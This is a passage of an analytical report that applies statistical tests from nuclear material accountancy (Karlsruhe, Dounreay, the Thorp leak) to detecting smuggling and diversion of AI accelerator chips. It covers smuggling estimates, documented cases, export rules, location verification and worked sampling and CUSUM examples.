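That alarm indicated a gain. The output instruments read higher on average than the input instruments, so more uranium seemed to leave the columns than to enter them. The running total could not have signaled this because it was set up to detect only losses. One alarm from four tests is weak evidence, and this one disappeared when Beedgen lowered the false alarm probability to 1%, or when he raised the assumed inventory error to 60%.

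Beedgen also found that the measurement system had wrongly recorded one column as empty for about 60 hours. He replaced the zeros with the last reading before the failure, 17.3 kg. He then averaged five hourly readings for each inventory, which by his estimate reduced a 60% error to about 25%. With these changes, none of the tests raised an alarm.

The apparent gain remained after the corrections, since the running total still drifted downward. The fault is also unlikely to have caused the alarm. A column that wrongly reads zero first produces an apparent loss, and the apparent gain comes only when the readings return, which was around period 12, judging by the timing of the data. The alarm more likely disappeared because the assumed errors grew. An inventory of zero has a calculated error of zero, so the original covariance matrix gave the first eight balances standard deviations of only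 9 to 14 kg, compared with 18 to 22 kg in the corrected matrix.

Even with the smaller errors, a slow loss would have been very hard to detect. Beedgen calculated from the flow sheet that a loss spread evenly over the 19 balances would have to total about 40 times the standard deviation of a single balance for the running-total test to detect it with 95% probability. That is roughly 320 kg, more than half of the uranium that entered the columns.

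### One Karlsruhe campaign, two error estimates

Seifert used plutonium balances from a real campaign at WAK, the reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe. Over the 20 balance periods, the inventory grew and the transfers varied considerably. He analyzed the series twice, changing only the assumed error of the inventory measurements.

For the first analysis, he used periods in which no plutonium entered or left the plant. The inventory should then stay constant, so any difference between two measurements of it comes from measurement error. This gave a rough estimate of 3.3%. For the second analysis, he combined target accuracies for volume and concentration measurements with the operator's average figures for each part of the plant. The results were very different:

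| | Error from repeated measurements | Error from target accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Random inventory error | 3.3% | 1.56% |
| Systematic inventory error | none assumed | 0.86% |
| Running total | no alarm | alarms in periods 2 and 4 |
| Page's test | no alarm | alarms from period 15 onward |
| GEMUF | no alarm | alarms in every period except the first |

Seifert thought the second estimate was too optimistic because it treated the whole plant as a single vessel and ignored how the plutonium was distributed. Initial calculations with measurements from each vessel agreed with the balances. GEMUF's many alarms also fit his explanation, because GEMUF is sensitive to underestimated errors.

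He concluded that the tests can be used to check the error model, provided that there has been no loss. At a safeguarded plant, however, the inspector is trying to find out whether there has been a loss. Adopting the larger error because it stops the alarms may hide a real one. Repeated measurements are a better reason to adopt it, but a loss could affect them too. In a period without transfers, the difference between two inventory measurements is itself an inventory difference, so a diverter who took plutonium during those periods would also have increased the error estimate.

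### A change of measurements at Dounreay

Dounreay in Scotland, where the UK reprocessed fuel from its prototype fast reactor, began experiments with near-real-time accountancy in 1980. Annibal studied the first part of the plant, where the staff cut up and dissolved the fuel and then measured the solution in an accountancy tank about once a day. The only real inventory differences in his thesis are 100 standardized values shown in a histogram, which looks roughly normal. He compared the tests on simulated records, but based the simulation on the plant's actual method of obtaining its figures, which had changed during the experiment.

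At first, the staff measured the dissolver's contents separately, and this imprecise measurement caused most of the error. An inventory difference had a standard deviation of about 300 g of uranium and plutonium, and neighboring differences had a correlation of about −0.4. Later, the staff instead used a calculation of how much material the spent fuel contained. The standard deviation fell to about 40 g, and the correlations became mostly positive. In the simulations, a threshold on single transformed differences had a 95% probability of detecting a sudden loss of about 1.2 kg with the measurement and about 0.2 kg with the calculation.

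This improvement has a drawback, because staff who calculate the dissolver's contents instead of measuring them can't notice a removal from the dissolver until the solution reaches the accountancy tank.

The change also meant that the analyst had to update the covariance matrix. Annibal warns that a simple transformation, which assumes a fixed correlation between neighboring balances, would give "grossly misleading" results with the new data. The simple transformation did detect constant losses more often than the correct one. It added part of each difference to the next, whereas the correct transformation subtracted it. Annibal didn't consider this a good reason to use the simple transformation, because other methods detected constant losses even better.

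He recommended one test for abrupt losses and another for protracted losses. For protracted losses, he preferred a Kalman filter that estimates a constant loss. The filter responded slowly, so he suggested using the running total for about the first 20 balances and then switching to the filter. He left systematic errors out of the filter because there was no information at Dounreay about their size. He notes that the estimate responds to a bias in the transfer measurements as well as to a loss.

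### The leak at Thorp

In 2005, accountancy revealed a real protracted loss at Thorp, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield in England. The plant dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and sent the liquor to suspended accountancy tanks. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, stirring the contents made a tank sway, and this motion most likely caused the leak by eventually breaking a pipe through metal fatigue. The liquor ran into a heavily shielded cell that nobody could enter.

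About 83,000 liters of liquor leaked, containing 22,000 kg of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* takes these quantities from the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the UK's nuclear regulator. All the liquor stayed in the cell, and the operator later recovered it, as Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* describes.

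The shipper-receiver difference revealed the leak. For each batch of fuel, it compares the amount the reactor operator declared with the amount Thorp measured in its accountancy tanks. The broken pipe lay just before one of these tanks, so the missing liquor was counted in the declared amount but not in the measured one.

The leak may have begun in July 2004, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). The accounts showed a small deviation that summer, but staff dismissed it. The deviation was 0.59%, according to Modern Power Systems, and the accepted margin was ±0.45%. Around 15 January 2005 the pipe broke more severely, and the leak grew. In March the difference reached 3%, almost seven times the margin. The operator shut down the plant on 18 April, and a camera inspection two days later found the leaked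 liquor in the cell.

The staff had other opportunities to find the leak. The cell's sump had a level gauge, but it was stuck, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Plant managers believed that Thorp wouldn't leak because it was new. HSE's report, which Bellona quotes, describes a culture that "seemed to allow instruments to operate in alarm mode" instead of finding the fault. The safety case had assumed that staff would detect such a leak within days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, but detection took at least eight months. A court fined the operator £500,000, and HSE's report listed 55 recommendations and actions.

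The history of the leak resembles the simulated losses that change over time. While the leak was small, staff could explain away the deviation it produced. The larger break in January made the discrepancy unmistakable, but it took about two months to show clearly in the accounts. Slow accountancy may partly explain the delay. Greenpeace International's critical review, *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2005), says that safeguards audits were often completed months after the plant had processed a batch.

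A cumulative test might have raised an alarm in the autumn of 2004 if the small deviation had persisted from batch to batch. But an earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the plant kept running for more than a month after the first clear signs appeared in the accounts.

### Current guidance and software

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has overseen nuclear accounts in the UK since the country left Euratom, which applies safeguards in the European Union. *Nuclear material accountancy* (2025) is the third edition of ONR's assessment guide. ONR published it after three years of experience with the guide, partly to align it more closely with the IAEA's expectations, and plans to review it in 2030.

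According to Annibal, the IAEA's goal was for an inspector to detect the diversion of a specified amount of material with 95% probability and a low risk of false alarms. The time limit for detection reflected how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. This goal doesn't determine which sequential test to use, and Annibal found in 1990 that no standard method had emerged.

Annibal points out that the usual false alarm probability of 5% can refer to each test or to a whole campaign. He applies it to the whole campaign, but suggests that a plant could also set a second, lower threshold for quick checks that don't interrupt production. The staff could then look for a simple cause while the evidence was still fresh.

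MAPIT, Sandia National Laboratories' open-source accountancy software, also lets users choose the threshold. Its tutorial *Exercise 4* shows how to do this for Page's test on the standardized transformed differences (SITMUF). The user starts with simulated records from a plant with no loss. Each record covers 270 days, which the tutorial treats as an operating year, with a balance every 416 hours and random and systematic errors of 0.5% in every measurement. The user adjusts the threshold until 5% of these records trigger an alarm. With that threshold, the test detects the tutorial's example of an abrupt loss in about 50–60% of records.

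The tutorial suggests 50 simulated records, or 20 on a slow computer, and uses 300 for its own plots. Fifty is very few for setting the threshold, since 5% of them is only two or three records. With 50 records, the standard error of the estimated false alarm probability is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 300. Setting a threshold for a real plant would require many more records, as well as simulated measurement errors that match those of the plant's instruments.

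### When the operator's figures are false

The tests assume that the operator's figures are genuine. A leak can't alter the accounts, and the staff who removed the uranium at Barnwell didn't try to hide it in the records, but an operator who diverts material deliberately can falsify the accounts to hide the removal.

Suppose the operator of the model reprocessing plant takes 8 kg of plutonium and overstates the closing inventory by the same amount. The expected inventory difference is then zero, so inspectors need their own measurements to find the loss. They add up the differences between the operator's figures and their own, giving each the sign its term has in the material balance, and call the total D. Closing inventories have a minus sign in the balance, so the 8 kg overstatement gives D an expected value of −8 kg. The statistic MUF − D (the inventory difference minus D) therefore has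 an expected value of 0 − (−8), or 8 kg.

If the operator doesn't falsify anything, the loss appears in MUF and the expected value of D is zero. If the operator falsifies data to hide only part of the loss, the hidden part and the part that appears in MUF still add up to 8 kg. The expected value of MUF − D is therefore the full loss, however much the operator hides.

This protection lowers the chance of detecting a loss when the data are genuine if the inspectors measure less precisely than the operator. If they remeasure everything, MUF − D is the balance calculated from their figures. Suppose its standard deviation is 8 kg, twice that of the operator's balance. With a false alarm probability of 5%, MUF − D then has a 26% chance of detecting the 8 kg loss, whether or not the operator falsifies the data. MUF alone has a 64% chance if the data are genuine, but only 5% if the operator hides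 the whole loss. In practice, inspectors remeasure only a sample, which adds uncertainty.

The overstated closing inventory becomes the opening inventory for the next balance period. If the operator reports the next closing inventory correctly, the missing 8 kg appears as a loss in that period. To keep hiding it, the operator has to overstate every later inventory too, which gives the inspectors more opportunities to find the falsification.

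*Verification of the near real time accountancy data*, a 1983 conference paper from the German armed forces university in Munich, takes these constraints into account. Earlier work had shown that MUF − D is the best statistic for a single period under certain assumptions. For a series of periods, the paper finds that a combination of MUF and D, weighted according to their variances, gives a higher overall detection probability. Jaech had introduced this combination some years earlier. The result covers only whether the inspector detects the diversion by the end of the record, not how soon.

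## How AI accelerators leak and what records exist

Accelerators should be much easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so staff can count them instead of measuring them. But no authority appears to keep a balance of accelerators across the supply chain. Chip designers, server makers, customs offices and data-center operators each hold some of the records, and most of what outsiders know about diversion comes from court cases and journalism.

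Whether a shipment counts as diversion also depends on the export rules in force at the time. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it lifted that restriction in July. Since December 2025 it has allowed some sales of the stronger H200.

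### Estimates of the total

Most later estimates build on one that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, according to CNAS, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of China's capacity for training AI models.

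The most detailed later estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It covers 2024 and 2025 and estimates the total in two ways, from diversion and from resale. For diversion, Epoch AI listed allegations from indictments and news reports, discounted them for errors, and scaled them up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but considered 10% to 80% plausible (a note to the report gives 10% to 60%). For resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, using ranges for 2024 of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer.

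Epoch AI also compares its results with those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The table shows median numbers of chips, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

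Because newer chips are more powerful, Epoch AI also expresses its total as computing capacity. The 466,000 chips have about the same capacity as 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The agreement between the three medians is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model follows CNAS's method. Epoch AI then combined its two sides by averaging random draws from each, which narrowed the range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent, but both sides rely on some of the same news reports.

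None of these estimates shows the loss pattern. Epoch AI divides its 2024 total among the quarters, with shares rising from 18% to 33%, but it derived these shares from H100 production in the preceding quarter, not from observed losses.

The true total could also be well above Epoch AI's median. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a news report that a single network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relied on two people who know one of the network's alleged organizers. If it is right, that network alone moved about half as many chips as the median estimate.

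### Documented cases

The labels "abrupt" and "protracted" below are based on monthly balances, since customs offices publish trade figures about once a month. With yearly balances, a flow that lasts six months would count as abrupt.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with smuggling. They allege that the defendants sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI puts this at about 80,000 chips. According to Grunewald, the reported buyer was a firm in Bangkok, and the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

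The scheme allegedly grew over time, so the loss as a whole was protracted, but part of it was abrupt. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, or about 16,000 chips at the same average price. The case has not yet established how many of the other chips reached China.

In a smaller case, smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. That is about 1,300 chips a month.

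The closest documented example of a slow leak is much smaller still. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one large server. C4ADS counted only chips named in the trade data, so the real flow was almost certainly larger.

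Malaysian customs officers have intercepted two abrupt diversions. At Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, they seized 72 servers that the exporter had declared as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026; value in Singapore dollars). The other shipment, worth 12.2 million US dollars, was labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

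### An inventory difference of 50,000 chips

A book inventory has been compared with a count in one case, that of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The inventory difference was therefore about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

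Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the difference may not be a loss. Nvidia later visited more of the company's warehouses and said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Grunewald also reports that two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

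If the chips were in warehouses all along, they resemble holdup in a reprocessing plant, which is material still in the plant but missing from the count. If they went to China, a single audit after almost three years can't show whether they left in one month or gradually.

Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations, so that total would fall by about 40% if Nvidia's later statement is right. Epoch AI allowed for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution fall as low as zero in its simulations.

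### Four routes and their traces

In most of the known cases, the chips seem to have left before anyone installed them. A front company orders the servers, receives them and sends them on. A balance that starts at the data center would miss these chips because they never enter the account. The boundary has to include the seller, so that every chip sold counts as a receipt until someone finds it in a rack. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed in effect worked this way.

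A diverter can also remove chips from a working data center. The next count would come up short unless the diverter hid the loss. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cites a 2024 investigation by The Information into smugglers who knew an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. An inspector who only read the labels would have found nothing missing. To detect the substitution, the inspector would have to open the servers or read the chips' identifiers electronically.

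False reports that chips failed or were scrapped are even harder to detect in a balance. If an operator records 100 chips as scrapped and sells them, the books and the count both fall by 100, and the inventory difference stays at zero. A falsified shipment from a plutonium plant poses the same problem. No one seems to have been prosecuted for this kind of diversion so far, but that may only be because few people have checked what happens to broken chips.

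Remote use doesn't show up in any balance, because the chip stays where it is. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal at the time if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Epoch AI excludes them from its smuggling estimate.

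Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Even a perfect chip count would therefore miss a substantial part of the access that export controls are meant to prevent.

### Records that could feed a balance

A full balance would follow chips from the factory to the scrapyard. The table lists the records it could use:

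| Record | Who holds it | How often it is updated |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers, packaging and memory | Manufacturers and chip designers | Quarterly in public estimates |
| Sales | Chip designers, server makers and distributors | Quarterly in public accounts, by revenue |
| Imports and exports | Customs authorities | Monthly, often only by value |
| Serial numbers | Chip and server makers, buyers | At sale, repair or inspection |
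| Installed chips | Data-center operators | No common schedule |
| Returns and scrapping | Manufacturers, operators and recyclers | No public series |

The supply chain for making AI chips is narrow enough for outsiders to follow. Each quarter, Epoch AI estimates how many advanced wafers and how much packaging and high-bandwidth memory the leading chip designers use. TSMC in Taiwan makes the wafers and does the packaging. These inputs limit how many chips can exist, but wafer estimates don't give an exact count of finished chips because some chips fail and chip sizes differ.

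Chip designers know how many chips they sell but mostly don't publish the numbers, so outsiders infer them from revenue. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, and its fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI has to allocate revenue to chip types and interpolate between dates.

Errors in such accounts can be larger than the diversion. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its figures on who owns the world's AI chips because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category. The mistake had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025. In a balance built on these data, the correction would have looked like a loss of about a million H100-equivalents, even though the actual number of chips had not changed.

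Customs records are published more often. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses them for a monthly series of global AI-related imports, and Taiwan publishes monthly exports of computer systems by destination. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. Such an increase can reflect new data centers as well as smuggling, and the value of a shipment doesn't show how many accelerators it contains.

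Analysts can compare two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. This resembles the shipper-receiver difference that revealed the leak at Thorp, except that here the receiver reports more than the shipper.

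Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to give customs a false description or destination, but selling the chips isn't illegal in China, so the importer has less reason to hide them. Trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The comparison is good evidence that one of the records is wrong, but it can't identify individual chips.

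Installed chips are the hardest part to observe from outside. Operators know what they own, but no common rule requires them to count their chips on a fixed date or publish the count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* estimates holdings from public information. It tracks ownership rather than use, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

### Licenses and reporting duties

A researcher at the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the US government has had no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. The responsible agency is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). US authorities have hidden location trackers in particularly risky shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they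 don't produce an inventory.

CNAS proposed a legal duty to notify the government of chip exports and later changes of ownership. BIS could use these notices to keep a book inventory for each owner. No such general duty exists yet, but some rules cover parts of it. Malaysia, for example, has required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Certain sales to companies with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Together, the licenses and reports could give BIS a fairly complete list of receipts for these five countries, but they don't show whether the chips are still there a year later.

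The same rule covers remote use by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other countries. BIS (2026) says this brings the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. To enforce it, BIS would need to know who uses the chips, which it can't learn by counting them.

The Chip Security Act would add checks after the sale. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. One permitted mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination (bill quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This option would supply the closing inventories that a balance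 needs, but Commerce could choose another.

Rehman objects that owners who know when an inspection will happen can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Allen's testimony about copied serial numbers supports this objection. A balance needs counts at regular dates, but unannounced inspections between those dates could make such preparations riskier.

As of early December 2026, the act is not law. Congress is considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense act on 3 December, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

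### Checking where a chip is

The bill also permits location checks by ping. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with an authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It is usually much closer, because signals travel more slowly in cables and the equipment adds its own delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that satellite positioning would work poorly, since its signals don't get through the walls of data centers and are easy to fake.

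Accounts differ on whether the industry is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing, but it has said publicly that its chips can already collect the necessary data.

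Estimates of the cost also differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The two reports may cover different systems, since CSET recommends that physical inspectors follow up on the leads.

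CSET recommends that a single body know where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands, and check whether it is there. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Its list would be the closest thing to a central registry of accelerators, and the results of its location pings would be frequent partial inventories.

The results would be partial because a chip can't respond if it is switched off, broken, in storage or disconnected from the network by a smuggler. The registry would show a growing number of unresponsive chips, and someone would have to visit the site to find out which were still there. CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and sees them as useful mainly for producing leads and raising smugglers' costs.

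In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one expert describes another method, in which neighboring machines regularly confirm each other's presence. The checks don't show where the machines are, but a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid notice. This suits detecting small removals from a large data center, but it wouldn't help if the entire cluster went to the wrong country before installation.

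### Chip accounting in proposals for an AI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit plan for counting chips under a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit the size of AI training runs and require monitoring of all large groups of chips.

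Owners would have to declare every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. National authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with the declarations. Inspectors from other countries would check samples of the sales data and accompany major transfers of chips. Authorities would have to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. They could take two years to register smaller ones.

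The limit of 16 chips serves much the same purpose as the significant quantity of plutonium. By the plan's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to complete a training run of the size the agreement bans, while 1,000 would take less than 12 days. A diverter who wanted to break the agreement quickly would therefore need far more than 16 chips, but could take them in small numbers from many sites.

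Scher and colleagues also count broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction, and governments could buy these chips to make sure nobody repairs them. These measures would close the scrapping route if inspectors check that the destroyed chips are the ones on the list.

The opening inventory is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Chips that disappeared before the first balance never appear in later inventory differences. Authorities would need old sales records, intelligence or informants to find them, and the plan relies on all three.

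Other proposals focus on what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries in which data-center operators record their workloads, in detail ranging from a brief list of training runs to everything needed to repeat one. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. An inventory balance would help only with the location check.

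No proposal found so far specifies a statistical test for a series of chip counts. Scher and colleagues describe cross-checks and spot checks, but they apparently give no false alarm probability and no rule for combining small discrepancies across counts.

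## Running the tests on accelerator counts

Whether the tests could detect slow diversion of accelerators depends on the records available. Three worked cases cover most of the range: a site with a list of serial numbers, a site where diverted accelerators are hidden among reported failures, and a country whose chip count analysts can only estimate. The fleet sizes, diversion amounts and error sizes are invented.

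### A site with serial numbers

Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators and inspectors have a list of their serial numbers. If they check every unit each month, they don't need a sequential test, because a count has no measurement error to hide a loss and a single missing unit is already a finding. Rogerson and Yamada make the same point about disease outbreaks in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, noting that for some biological agents one case justifies an alert without elaborate statistics.

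Checking 10,000 units takes a lot of work, so IAPS suggests that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample. Say they draw a fresh 200 from the list every month, while a thief removes 10 units before each visit. Any given missing unit has a 2% chance of being in that month's sample. At the first visit 10 units are missing, then 20, 30 and 40. Over four visits that makes 100 chances to draw a missing unit:

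detection probability = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

After six visits it is almost 99%. The timing of the theft matters in a different way than it does for plutonium:

| How the thief takes 40 units | Chance that inspectors find a missing unit by the fourth visit |
|---|---|
| All before the first visit | 96% |
| 10 before each visit | 87% |
| All just before the fourth visit | 55% |

In accelerator counts, a slow thief is easier to catch than one who takes everything at the last moment, because missing units stay missing. A list of serial numbers preserves old losses without adding errors, whereas a plutonium balance starts afresh each period, and an inspector who adds up the differences to detect earlier losses also adds up the old measurement errors. A thief who takes one accelerator a month, or 12 in a year, has a 79% chance of being caught within the year.

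US rules already require sampling of this kind for sealed, individually identified nuclear items. *Item monitoring*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a plant's sampling plan to have at least a 99% chance of detecting a loss of five "formula kilograms", equal to 2 kg of plutonium. For the most sensitive items, the plant must detect the loss within 30 days if the items are in a vault, and within three working days if they are elsewhere in the protected area. The chip inspectors would have to check about 1,090 units in a single visit to have a 99% chance of detecting a loss if 40 were missing, and 2,500 if 16 were missing.

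IAPS also proposes that BIS ask owners to send in chips chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. IAPS estimates that data centers already replace about 0.45% of their chips each year because of failures, and it expects the requests to add only a small fraction to that number. At the 10,000-unit site, 0.45% is 45 chips a year. Even if BIS requested slightly more, four a month, it would have only a 27% chance of finding the slow leak in the first year, when 120 units would be gone. Return requests work much better when a large share of the chips is missing. If 37% of a company's chips were gone, the size of the gap in Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed, ten requests would have a 99% chance of including a missing one.

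These tests require a current list of the accelerators on site. According to IAPS, the license applications and export filings that BIS holds show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today, and the general recordkeeping rules don't cover inventory logs. But foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep such logs and report twice a year.

### Leakage reported as failures

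If a thief strikes stolen units off the list as broken, the only trace is an unusually high number of failures.

Suppose a site normally reports 60 failed units a month, and someone adds 15 false ones. If failures are independent, the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore about 7.7, and a month with 75 failures isn't remarkable. To accumulate the evidence, an inspector can use a Poisson CUSUM, the version of Page's test for counts:

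S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + y(i) − k)

k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0)

Here y(i) is the number of failures reported in month i, λ0 is the normal monthly average, and λ1 is the average with the leak. A count y changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by y × ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0). This change is zero when y equals k, so a count of k favors neither hypothesis, as in the version for measurements. With averages of 60 and 75, k is 15/ln(1.25), or about 67.

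A threshold of 17.5 gives a false alarm about once in 20 years. The table shows approximately how the test then performs against leaks of different sizes:

| False failures per month | Average months until the alarm | Units lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 22 | 110 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 40 |

Whether 60 failures a month is realistic depends on the fleet's size and on what the operator counts as a failure. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 448 Nvidia A100s and 608 H100s at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days, which gives the 0.45% a year that IAPS uses. Six replacements are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and anything from about 0.2% to 1% a year would fit.

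Companies that train large models report far more failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes 220 of them to the chips or their memory and derives an annual failure rate of about 9%. More recently, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The chips and their memory caused just under a third of these, which implies an annual failure rate of roughly 3% per chip if each server holds eight. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many failures required repair by the vendor.

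| Source | What it counts | Rate | Fleet with 60 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Replaced chips | 0.45% a year | 160,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions caused by chips or their memory | about 3% a year | 22,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | Interruptions caused by chips or their memory | 9% a year | 8,000 |
| *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures at IBM | 2–5% a month | 1,200–3,000 |

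Most of the spread in published failure rates probably comes from different definitions of failure. The Illinois A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, but staff replaced only four of the chips because a reset or reboot usually clears the error. An inspector should therefore count only chips that leave the site for good. But someone who wants to hide diversion can cite the higher published rates, and an inspector without data from comparable sites would have little basis for objecting.

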